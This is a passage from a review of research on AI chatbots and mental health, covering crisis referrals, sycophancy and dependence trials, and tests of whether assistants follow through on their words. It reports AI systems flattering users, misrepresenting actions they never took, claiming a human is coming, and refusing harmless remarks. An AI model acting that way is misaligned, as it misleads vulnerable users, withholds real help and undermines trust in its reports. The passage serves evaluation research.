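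Even the top of the range for help in these logs is far below the 99.7% in Nepal and colleagues' test. Better models could explain much of the gap. The scripted users also stated their suicidal thoughts plainly at the start of a new conversation, while the real users may have done so after hundreds of messages about a romance with the chatbot or a discovery in physics. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a failure of ChatGPT's safeguards and the company's work to keep them reliable in long conversations. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries", which carry warning signs through a conversation and into later ones. A test that always begins with a new conversation can't measure how well these measures work.

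### How referrals feel to users

Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. A death, a betrayal or a family argument had set off many of the crises, and only four people (8%) described active suicidal thoughts when they opened the chatbot. Many had chosen it because nobody else was available, or because they feared that other people would judge them or find them a burden. One was upset with their boyfriend, the only person they could normally turn to.

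Most of these people thought the chatbot had helped, and 79.2% were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it calmed them enough to phone their therapist in the morning.

None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One person found it frustrating that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. The chatbot had recognised the danger and responded sensibly, but to this user the repetition seemed like a failure to listen.

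These accounts show that a chatbot can be part of a good outcome, but not how often it is. The researchers recruited people through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, so participants were probably more willing than most people to seek help. People who died or became too ill to answer a survey couldn't take part. The study also had no comparison group, and some of those who called a therapist or friend might have done so without the chatbot.

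Tang, Qian and colleagues studied chatbot refusals, which they define as any failure to engage with a request in the way the user expects. This includes changing the subject or telling someone to see a professional instead. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal.

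The survey also asked people to rate written examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals rated them 4.07 on average and users 3.64, both close to the midpoint, but opinions within each group varied widely. Across both groups, people expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the immediate ones (3.49). Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which probably made refusals look worse than they usually are.

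One user said of a refusal by ChatGPT, "I felt like I was losing a friend." Looking back, he thought it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance" and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. Another user was afraid to call 988 because the police might come. Crisis lines can involve emergency services when someone seems to be in immediate danger, so repeating the number would not have addressed her fear.

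A third user remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot told him that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor, which he found infantilising. People who get such replies to harmless remarks may take a referral less seriously in a crisis.

Professionals also saw a risk that referrals could feel like rejection. One said that a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. One professional noted that therapists also upset clients when they have to call for emergency help, but can try to repair the relationship afterwards, and doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

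Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this possible harm Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm, meaning the distress a chatbot causes when its safety rules suddenly cut off an emotional conversation. They reason by analogy with therapy, where ending treatment without warning can leave a client feeling abandoned. The idea is plausible, and the interviews provide examples that fit it. But the paper is conceptual. It illustrates the harm with an anonymous social media post and has no data on how often the harm occurs or how serious it is.

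They also propose a gentler procedure. The chatbot would explain its limits early on, validate the user's feelings, describe any rule that prevents it from continuing, and offer a choice of next steps. Nobody has tested this either, and warmer wording might not please everyone. One user interviewed by Tang, Qian and colleagues preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them, while gentle ones made it harder to tell what was happening. Some of the suggested lines also risk misleading people. In one, the chatbot speaks of staying within "what's safe for both of us", which implies that it could be in danger too.

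### Whether to repeat a referral

Suppose a user writes that they don't want to be alive, and the chatbot refers them to the 988 crisis line. The user replies that they called once and the police came. If the chatbot says it understands and gives the number again, it has acknowledged the objection without responding to it. If it says "I'm here for you" and stops mentioning the crisis line, it has done what the user asked, but the user still has no person to talk to.

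Clinicians generally favour persistent referral. Whiteside told Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that a chatbot should act as a bridge to other people and become more directive as the user's distress rises. She describes a suicidal crisis as tunnel vision, in which people mostly want relief and find it hard to imagine feeling differently, though they may feel differently within days or even hours. Someone who declines help might therefore accept it an hour later. The professionals Tang, Qian and colleagues interviewed also mostly supported referral, even though it could feel like abandonment, because they considered a chatbot's crisis support too unpredictable.

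Users have good reasons to object to repeated referrals. They often turn to a chatbot because they can't get other help or don't trust it, so a referral may send them back to help that has already failed them. Irritated users can also leave the conversation, and the chatbot then can't recommend any help. Several users wanted the chatbot to keep talking with them while it set limits, and to suggest help that suited their circumstances.

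The two positions are closer than they seem, because few clinicians recommend repeating the same message over and over. One professional suggested asking whether the user would rather phone 988 or text a crisis line. Another suggested that the chatbot later ask whom the user had contacted and, if they had contacted no one, encourage them to pause and do it then. Ajmani and colleagues propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say, though they note that these may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate emergency help. For the user who fears the police, the chatbot could ask what happened last time, check whether they are in immediate danger, and help them write to a friend.

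It is uncertain how many people this would help. Many people don't follow a referral even when a human makes it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, cites a study of a US crisis line in which 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care went on to use it. We shouldn't expect a chatbot to do better just by repeating its referral.

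*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch trial that tested whether responding to people's reasons for not contacting a helpline works better than general advice. The researchers recruited visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of contacting it. Everyone first chose a reason from a list, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. They were then randomly assigned to see either general advice or a message about their reason that quoted counsellors and someone who had sought help.

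Among the 772 people who finished the trial, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. People who got the tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the researchers couldn't check whether they did. More than a third of those who started the trial dropped out.

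The trial tested the effect of responding to people's reasons but not the effect of asking for them, because both groups had given their reasons. About a third of each group used the link, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the website's ordinary self-test go on to the contact page. Being asked for a reason may have helped, but so may the choice at the end between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". A prewritten message is also a much weaker intervention than a conversation with a chatbot, which can respond to what the person says next.

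No study described here has compared ways of responding to suicidal chatbot users who decline help. Withholding a crisis number from some of them would be unethical, but researchers could give everyone the number and vary how the chatbot responds when someone declines it. The chatbot might repeat the referral, ask what is stopping the person from getting help, or continue the conversation while checking on their safety. Researchers would need to find out whether people reached anyone and were safe the next day, since a satisfied user may still be in danger. They would also need clinicians ready to step in.

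Until such a trial exists, an app could keep the crisis line's number on the screen throughout the conversation. The chatbot could then use its replies to ask what makes calling hard.

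## Wellbeing and dependence over weeks of use

Many people talk to an assistant about the same worries for weeks. The user with the overdue rent may feel relief at the end of a conversation, while wellbeing includes whether they are sleeping, coping and seeing friends a month later. They may also have come to depend on the assistant, relying on it in a way that is hard to stop or that displaces other help, such as a debt adviser. Frequent use isn't dependence by itself, because people also return to things that help them.

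### How relief could bring people back

Suppose the user's worry rises by two points each day that the letter to the landlord goes unsent, and a sympathetic conversation lowers it by two points for the evening. After two weeks, the user has had 14 conversations that each brought relief, but is as worried as at the start and owes two more weeks' rent. If the assistant had helped write the letter on the first evening, one conversation might have been enough.

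*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes two benefits of a supportive relationship: comfort in distress (a "safe haven") and the security to pursue one's goals (a "secure base"). An assistant that offers only sympathy may comfort users without helping them pursue their goals.

If this account is right, people who get a more soothing assistant should choose to return to it more often, mainly about problems they haven't solved. They should return less once they solve them. If they kept returning just as often, they would have some other reason, such as enjoying the company. It would also count against the account if frequent users made more progress than others, since relief might then be helping them to act.

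Researchers could test this account with an app like Flourish, in which conversations with an AI coach lead into short wellbeing activities (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026). They could remove the activities for a randomly chosen half of users, then compare the two groups' wellbeing and how often they returned. None of the trials below did this, but they test parts of the account.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

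Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that try to befriend the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to its internal activity or subtracting it. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths, to personal topics or UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 90% of participants (1,820) reached the last session, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

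The relationship-seeking versions left people's mood 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions did, although this benefit shrank over the month. People also rated them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People never found them reliably more helpful.

The extra relief did not improve wellbeing. After four weeks, users of the two kinds of chatbot differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations).

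In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters with it all month, and worse than that of people who had discussed policy. Personal conversations may therefore have taken up time that people could have spent better, without doing direct harm. But the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

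People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They reported more sadness when the week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points out of 100) and were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points). Both effects were greatest when the relationship-seeking was moderate. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat below that level, so ordinary products may already be close to the level that creates the most attachment.

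Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants liked their chatbot less over the month but grew sadder about parting from it. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also personal, one more person showed it for every 11.

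Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a sign of "dependency formation", a strong term for it. Their classification used only the direction of each trend, so even slight changes counted. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers also set the timetable, so the trial can't show whether anyone found it hard to stop or gave up other help.

The results support part of the account, that a more pleasant chatbot can make people want more of it without making them better off. They don't show that unsolved problems were the reason. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so we can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of sycophancy.

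### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study. The researchers excluded people who skipped three days in a row or sent very few messages, so the results may miss those who found the chatbot useless or upsetting.

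The table shows how each factor was related to scores at the end of the trial, after adjusting for starting scores.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More daily use (by one standard deviation) | +0.03 | +0.10 |

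All of these differences are small. The two voices are the most relevant comparison, because the researchers instructed the engaging one to be warmer. An automated classifier found empathy in 43% of the engaging voice's replies and 29% of the neutral voice's. Users of the engaging voice were not noticeably lonelier or more dependent at the end than users of the neutral one, so the trial gives no sign that warmth alone creates dependence. However, the two voices also sounded different, and the trial did not test what happens when either one ignores a request.

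The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups, but the researchers also adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. People spent more time with the voice versions, so the assignment itself affected usage time, and adjusting for it can bias the comparison. Novelty may also have affected the results, since nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

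The last row shows only a correlation, because participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, even allowing for their starting scores. Long conversations may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have talked for longer. Across all participants, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. Every group used ChatGPT, so the time of year, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes.

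A smaller trial did include people who used no chatbot. In that study, reported in 2025, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant overall difference to social health or relationships.

### Why heavy users may be worse off

Studies of people who already use companion chatbots cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 (37%) again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but they couldn't randomly assign people to use a chatbot companion for a year, so another event,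 such as the end of a marriage, might have led someone both to turn to the chatbot and to feel worse.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. This fits the idea that unhappy people use chatbots for relief, and gives no support to the idea that doing so makes them unhappier. Someone who uses a chatbot instead of getting treatment could still be worse off, because treatment might have helped them recover.

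### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial from that year. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Of these participants, 84.3% completed every session, while 90% of the group without AI completed both of its surveys.

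The sycophantic version affirmed participants' views. The researchers created the neutral version by having a second model remove validating or affirming language from each reply, so the comparison does not separate the effects of validation from those of agreement.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic version, and the difference grew over the three weeks. Its users felt better straight after the conversations, but their emotional wellbeing over the trial was no better than with the other versions. They spent just as much time with other people, but were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had used the neutral version (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations).

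Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by an AI makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. Their statistical analysis fits this, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the result also doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied without AI.

Two shorter experiments by the same team suggest how sympathy could displace other help. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral version. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) but no differently for practical advice and new perspectives. In the other, 592 people had a similar conversation, then thought about discussing the situation with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already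 talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them. If the user with the overdue rent felt this way, they might not phone the friend who knows a good debt adviser. However, the researchers didn't check whether anyone actually talked to the person they had in mind.

Good advice may not be enough to improve wellbeing either. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about health, careers and relationships. People reported following the AI's advice, but this did not improve their wellbeing. A trial of relief without progress should therefore measure whether people took the advice and whether the problem was solved.

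### When validation keeps the user from changing

An assistant that agrees too readily can also discourage users from changing their own behaviour. In the rent example, by contrast, the assistant should have changed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied this effect in conflicts between people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

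In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind and then an AI reply that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with Reddit's verdict. Participants answered as if they were the person in the conflict. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The researchers then asked how willing participants were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

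Sycophantic replies reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict by 28% in the written scenarios and by 10% in the live conversations (0.49 points on a seven-point scale). They also increased people's certainty that they were right, by 62% and 25% respectively. Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published a version of this research in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation could reduce willingness to repair a conflict.

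The experiment with written scenarios also varied whether the AI sounded human or machine-like. Affirming replies had similar effects in both styles, which suggests that the harm came from the agreement rather than the friendly wording. An assistant could therefore tell someone that an argument with their sister sounds painful and still ask how she saw it.

An important weakness of the live experiment is that the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they made up with anyone. We also don't know exactly how the AI's agreement had its effect. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person's perspective less often. But in another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with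 a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

Cheng and colleagues use "dependence" in their title, but their experiments measured trust and willingness to return after a single conversation. These could lead to dependence, but they would also follow from a useful conversation. Cheng and colleagues point out that they give developers a commercial reason to keep sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

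### How many people use chatbots for support

Small effects matter more if many people experience them. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help, as have almost half of users with severe psychological distress. Both figures exclude people who don't use AI, so the shares of all adults are lower. Of the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

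Most people who use chatbots for mental health support seem satisfied. For *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public and 73 psychology students between October 2025 and March 2026. In the public sample, 80.1% found the conversations helpful and 11% reported negative experiences, including feeling misunderstood, flattery, wrong information and unwanted topics that kept coming up. Among students, 53% found the conversations helpful and three (4.1%) reported negative experiences.

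The 11% isn't an estimate of how often chatbots cause harm. The researchers recruited the public sample through LinkedIn, news articles and lectures, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. People who stopped using chatbots after one bad conversation may have been less likely to reply. People may also fail to notice some harms. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants liked the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

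Bernaerts and colleagues also gave participants the short questionnaire on working alliance with software. People with higher alliance scores used chatbots for support more often, with a rank correlation of 0.26 in the public sample (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.38) and 0.36 among students. A sense of working together may bring people back, or people may grow fonder of a chatbot they use often. The researchers did not ask whether participants' problems had improved, so these results cannot distinguish chatbots that help users make progress from those that only soothe them.

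Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on mental health harms and concluded that it is unclear how often most of the proposed harms occur or how they affect users. Of the 36 articles on dependence, 19 measured correlations at a single point in time and only one was an experiment. In another, a survey of 1,000 users, 76% showed light to moderate dependence. That figure is hard to interpret because researchers often adapt such questionnaires from ones about smartphones or social media, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. The review deliberately left out research on benefits, so we can't use it to judge whether chatbots do more harm than good.

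### Who is most vulnerable

Some groups may do badly whichever assistant they use. Suppose lonely people finish a trial at 3 out of 4 on a loneliness scale with either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and everyone else finishes at 2 with either one. Loneliness predicts a worse outcome here, but the choice of chatbot makes no difference to anyone. To show that lonely people are more vulnerable to the warm chatbot, researchers would have to find what statisticians call moderation, which here means a bigger difference between the two chatbots among lonely people than among others.

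Researchers have tested whether social isolation changes these effects, with mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy had similar effects on people with strong and weak social networks. In Fang and colleagues' trial, personal conversations reduced contact with other people more among participants who already had little of it. That effect was small and one of many the researchers tested, so it may be due to chance.

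Other research on isolation mainly shows who uses chatbots and how. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which people with few offline contacts were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and this use was associated with lower wellbeing. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews evidence that feeling heard by a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can make it worse, particularly for people with little human support. An isolated person could therefore benefit from a single conversation but be worse off after a year of them.

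None of the longer trials described here shows that severe distress increases the harm. Kirk and colleagues, for example, studied the general population and warn that vulnerable users could fare worse. People with diagnosed conditions improved in the Therabot trial, so severe distress doesn't necessarily lead to harm.

Delusional thinking has the most alarming case reports but some of the weakest evidence. Moore and colleagues studied logs only from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, so their study can't identify who is most at risk. Diel and colleagues found seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the other tested how models replied to simulated users. A chatbot that confirms every suspicion is plausibly more dangerous for someone already losing touch with reality, but no study has measured how much more. Allan Brooks's case shows that people with no history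 of mental illness can be at risk too.

The case for treating young people as more vulnerable also rests mostly on assumption. The trials by Kirk, Fang, Ibrahim and their colleagues all recruited adults. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants became slightly more dependent, but this is little evidence about teenagers. The study of 3,843 adolescents did not compare them with adults.

Many users also get care elsewhere. In the Belgian public sample, 42% were in psychological treatment and another 40% had been in the past. Of those in treatment, 64% hadn't told their therapist about the chatbot, so the therapist couldn't correct bad advice or notice if the chatbot was taking over part of the therapy. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same chatbot does more harm to people without a therapist. It could do them more good if their only alternative is no help.

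## Testing whether an assistant's actions match its words

Trials with real users take months, but developers can test how an assistant behaves before anyone relies on it. Many of these tests score a single reply. Suppose a simulated user writes that they can't see the point of being alive. The assistant says it is sorry they are in so much pain, asks whether they are safe and gives the number of a crisis line. This reply would get full marks on a test that checks for empathy and a hotline number. But the test ends there, so the score would be the same even if the user then turned down the crisis line and the assistant offered only sympathy for the rest of the night.

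Nearly every conversation in Nepal and colleagues' test would have passed a check of the first reply alone, including those in which the chatbot stopped recommending outside help as soon as the user declined it. Single-reply tests are also now too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Anthropic reported that three of its 2025 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single requests involving clear risk.

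Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compares this with medical training, where examiners judge a trainee doctor's whole interview with an actor rather than a single line. Several newer chatbot tests cover whole conversations, but most look for harmful replies and do not check whether the assistant did what it said it would.

### What current tests score

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the version that the mental health company Spring Health developed with clinicians. A language model plays 100 characters, 90 of them at some risk of suicide and 10 at none. Each character has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

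A second model then judges whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human care, was supportive and suitably validating, and stayed within the proper limits of an AI. The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and moves on to the next area when it finds a failure. It scores support and guidance to human care separately, so extra sympathy can't make up for a missing referral.

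VERA-MH assesses only the text of a single conversation. It ignores pop-ups and any transfer to a human, so the judge can't check whether a promised transfer took place. It also can't test whether a chatbot retains a safety plan it helped write in an earlier conversation. Spring Health (2026) published a draft extension in September that covers harm from other people. The extension could help catch failures such as Wysa offering a grounding exercise to a client who said she was being abused.

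An October 2026 test shows how far warmth and practical help can diverge. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of six products. A model played six characters from Singapore, including teenagers and an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. GPT-5.4 labelled each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs, and seven protective ones, such as listening without judgement.

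The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, listened without judgement about 60% as often as the general-purpose chatbots when the characters had no plan. Their score for crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Recognising the danger didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok 4.3 recognised it in 85.0% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest share of such conversations, at 10.0%.

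A conversation in this test is labelled "green" overall if the judge finds no harmful behaviour, even if it finds no protective behaviour. Liao and colleagues point out that green doesn't mean the support was adequate. An assistant that replied "that sounds hard" 20 times might well get that label. The six experts who validated the scoring rubric rated its definitions, not GPT-5.4's labels, so their approval doesn't show that the labels were accurate.

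Other failures build up from replies that look harmless. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot for reassurance about contamination. The chatbot reassures them, the relief is brief, and they ask again. Each reply is kind, but the repeated reassurance helps keep the disorder going.

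To detect such patterns, Weilnhammer and colleagues defined 30 kinds of user by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission to do something risky. A model simulated each kind of user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge scored every turn for 13 kinds of risk. *Nature Medicine* later published the research as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026).

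The chatbots' concerning behaviour tended to increase as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user showed signs of mania or psychosis. In some conversations it rose and then fell again. The University of Oxford reports that replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. It also warns that the study was a deliberate stress test and can't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. According to the preprint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was also the safest of the nine chatbots, so the test is worth repeating with another model playing the users.

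AI developers run their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the percentage of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. A conversation with 19 harmless replies and one dangerous one would score 95%. A conversation with 20 sympathetic but unhelpful replies could score 100%, because being sympathetic doesn't violate any of the policies.

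OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a broader benchmark that the company built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, which is useful because most people who get sympathy instead of help are not in immediate danger.

Results can also depend on whether the tester uses the model alone or the finished app. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the instructions its claude.ai app gives the models. People who use these models through another company's app may not benefit from that change. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

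Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how models differ from the apps built on them. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions and scored 14 behaviours. Newer models were much better at responding to an obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as roleplay about suicide.

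### Three tests of follow-through

A tester can check whether an assistant acts on its words by seeing whether it still follows a correction several turns later, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether it keeps helping after the user declines a referral.

**Corrections.** In the rent example, the tester first records the assistant's default format, as in *ReFormBench*. The user then asks for short answers without lists and moves on to other topics. After two, ten and twenty more turns, the user asks a question that would normally produce a list. Software can count the words and bullet points, so nobody has to judge whether the assistant kept its promise. If the product has a memory, the tester repeats the question in a new conversation the next day.

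The tester also needs to know whether the assistant can do the task, since the models in *Feedback Friction* often failed to reach a right answer even with good feedback. The tester can check this by giving the full, corrected request in a single message. An assistant that succeeds with that message but fails in the conversation can do the task but has not kept to the correction. The test should also include a few questions that call for an exception. If the user asks for a packing list, an assistant that refuses to write one has applied the preference against lists too rigidly.

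**Claimed actions.** The tester asks the assistant to set a reminder, send an email or report a problem to its developer. The necessary tool works in some conversations, is broken in others and is missing in the rest. The tester then checks the calendar, the outbox or the server's log, which the assistant can't edit. The assistant passes if it did what it claimed or said plainly that it couldn't. It fails if it claimed an action that never happened or promised one that nothing could carry out. The tester should also ask, "Did you really send it?", because when Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT such questions, it invented more details.

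OpenAI already runs tests of this kind on programming tasks. One counts how often a model falsely claims to have completed an action, run a check, had access to a tool or continued working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needs to search the web but has no search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the programming tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions that normally discourage it, so the absolute failure rates would overstate the problem in ordinary use.

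The same method would work for the claims made to Brooks and Zane Shamblin. The tester gives the assistant no way to contact anyone, has a distressed user ask for a human, and counts every reply that says a person is coming.

**Declined referrals.** The simulated user declines a referral to outside help and gives a reason, such as fear that the police will come. The assistant passes if it checks on the user's safety, responds to the reason and suggests an option that takes it into account. It fails if it only repeats the phone number or only says that it is there for them. The user should keep talking about the crisis for at least ten more turns so that the assistant has a chance to bring up outside help again.

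Clinicians would have to write the scoring guide, and their disagreements about what makes a good reply would limit its precision. The test also needs users who are sad but not at risk, or an assistant could score well by sending everyone to a crisis line. VERA-MH includes ten such characters.

### Measuring the gap

The results of each test can go into a single figure, the share of conversations in which the assistant acknowledges the user's message but does not act on it:

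gap = conversations with acknowledgement but no uptake ÷ all conversations.

In a hypothetical test, a tester runs 200 conversations, each containing a reasonable correction that the assistant is able to follow. The assistant acknowledges the correction in 180 of them and changes its behaviour in 108 of those. The gap between its words and actions is the other 72 conversations out of 200, or 36%. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 43%, so 200 conversations are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank two similar models.

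A developer could reduce this figure without making the assistant more useful. The table compares the original model with two others, all invented. The original is assumed to change also in 12 of the 20 conversations where it doesn't acknowledge the correction, which brings its total uptake to 120 out of 200.

| Invented model | Acknowledges | Gap | Uptake | Gives in to false corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
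| Original | 180 of 200 | 36% | 60% | 15 of 100 |
| Quieter | 60 of 200 | 12% | 60% | 15 of 100 |
| Compliant | 180 of 200 | 4.5% | 95% | 70 of 100 |

The quieter model changes its behaviour exactly as often as the original but says "you're right" less often, so fewer of its failures count towards the gap. Reporting uptake across all conversations shows that its behaviour has not improved.

A compliant model follows more corrections, but it will also accept false ones, such as that London is not the capital of the United Kingdom. To catch this, the tester needs a separate set of conversations in which the user's correction is wrong and the assistant should keep its answer. The tester should also count replies that say "you're right" to a false correction and then repeat the true answer.

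An honest refusal of a request that the assistant can't carry out should count as uptake. Otherwise, such refusals would widen the gap.

Using the gap as a measure also assumes that an empty apology harms users (that D is negative), because the gap counts an empty apology as a failure but not silent inaction. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* assumes the opposite, giving a higher score to a system that acknowledges a correction and ignores it than to one that ignores it silently. Until researchers have measured D, testers should publish acknowledgement and uptake separately as well as the gap.

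### Judges, simulated users and cost

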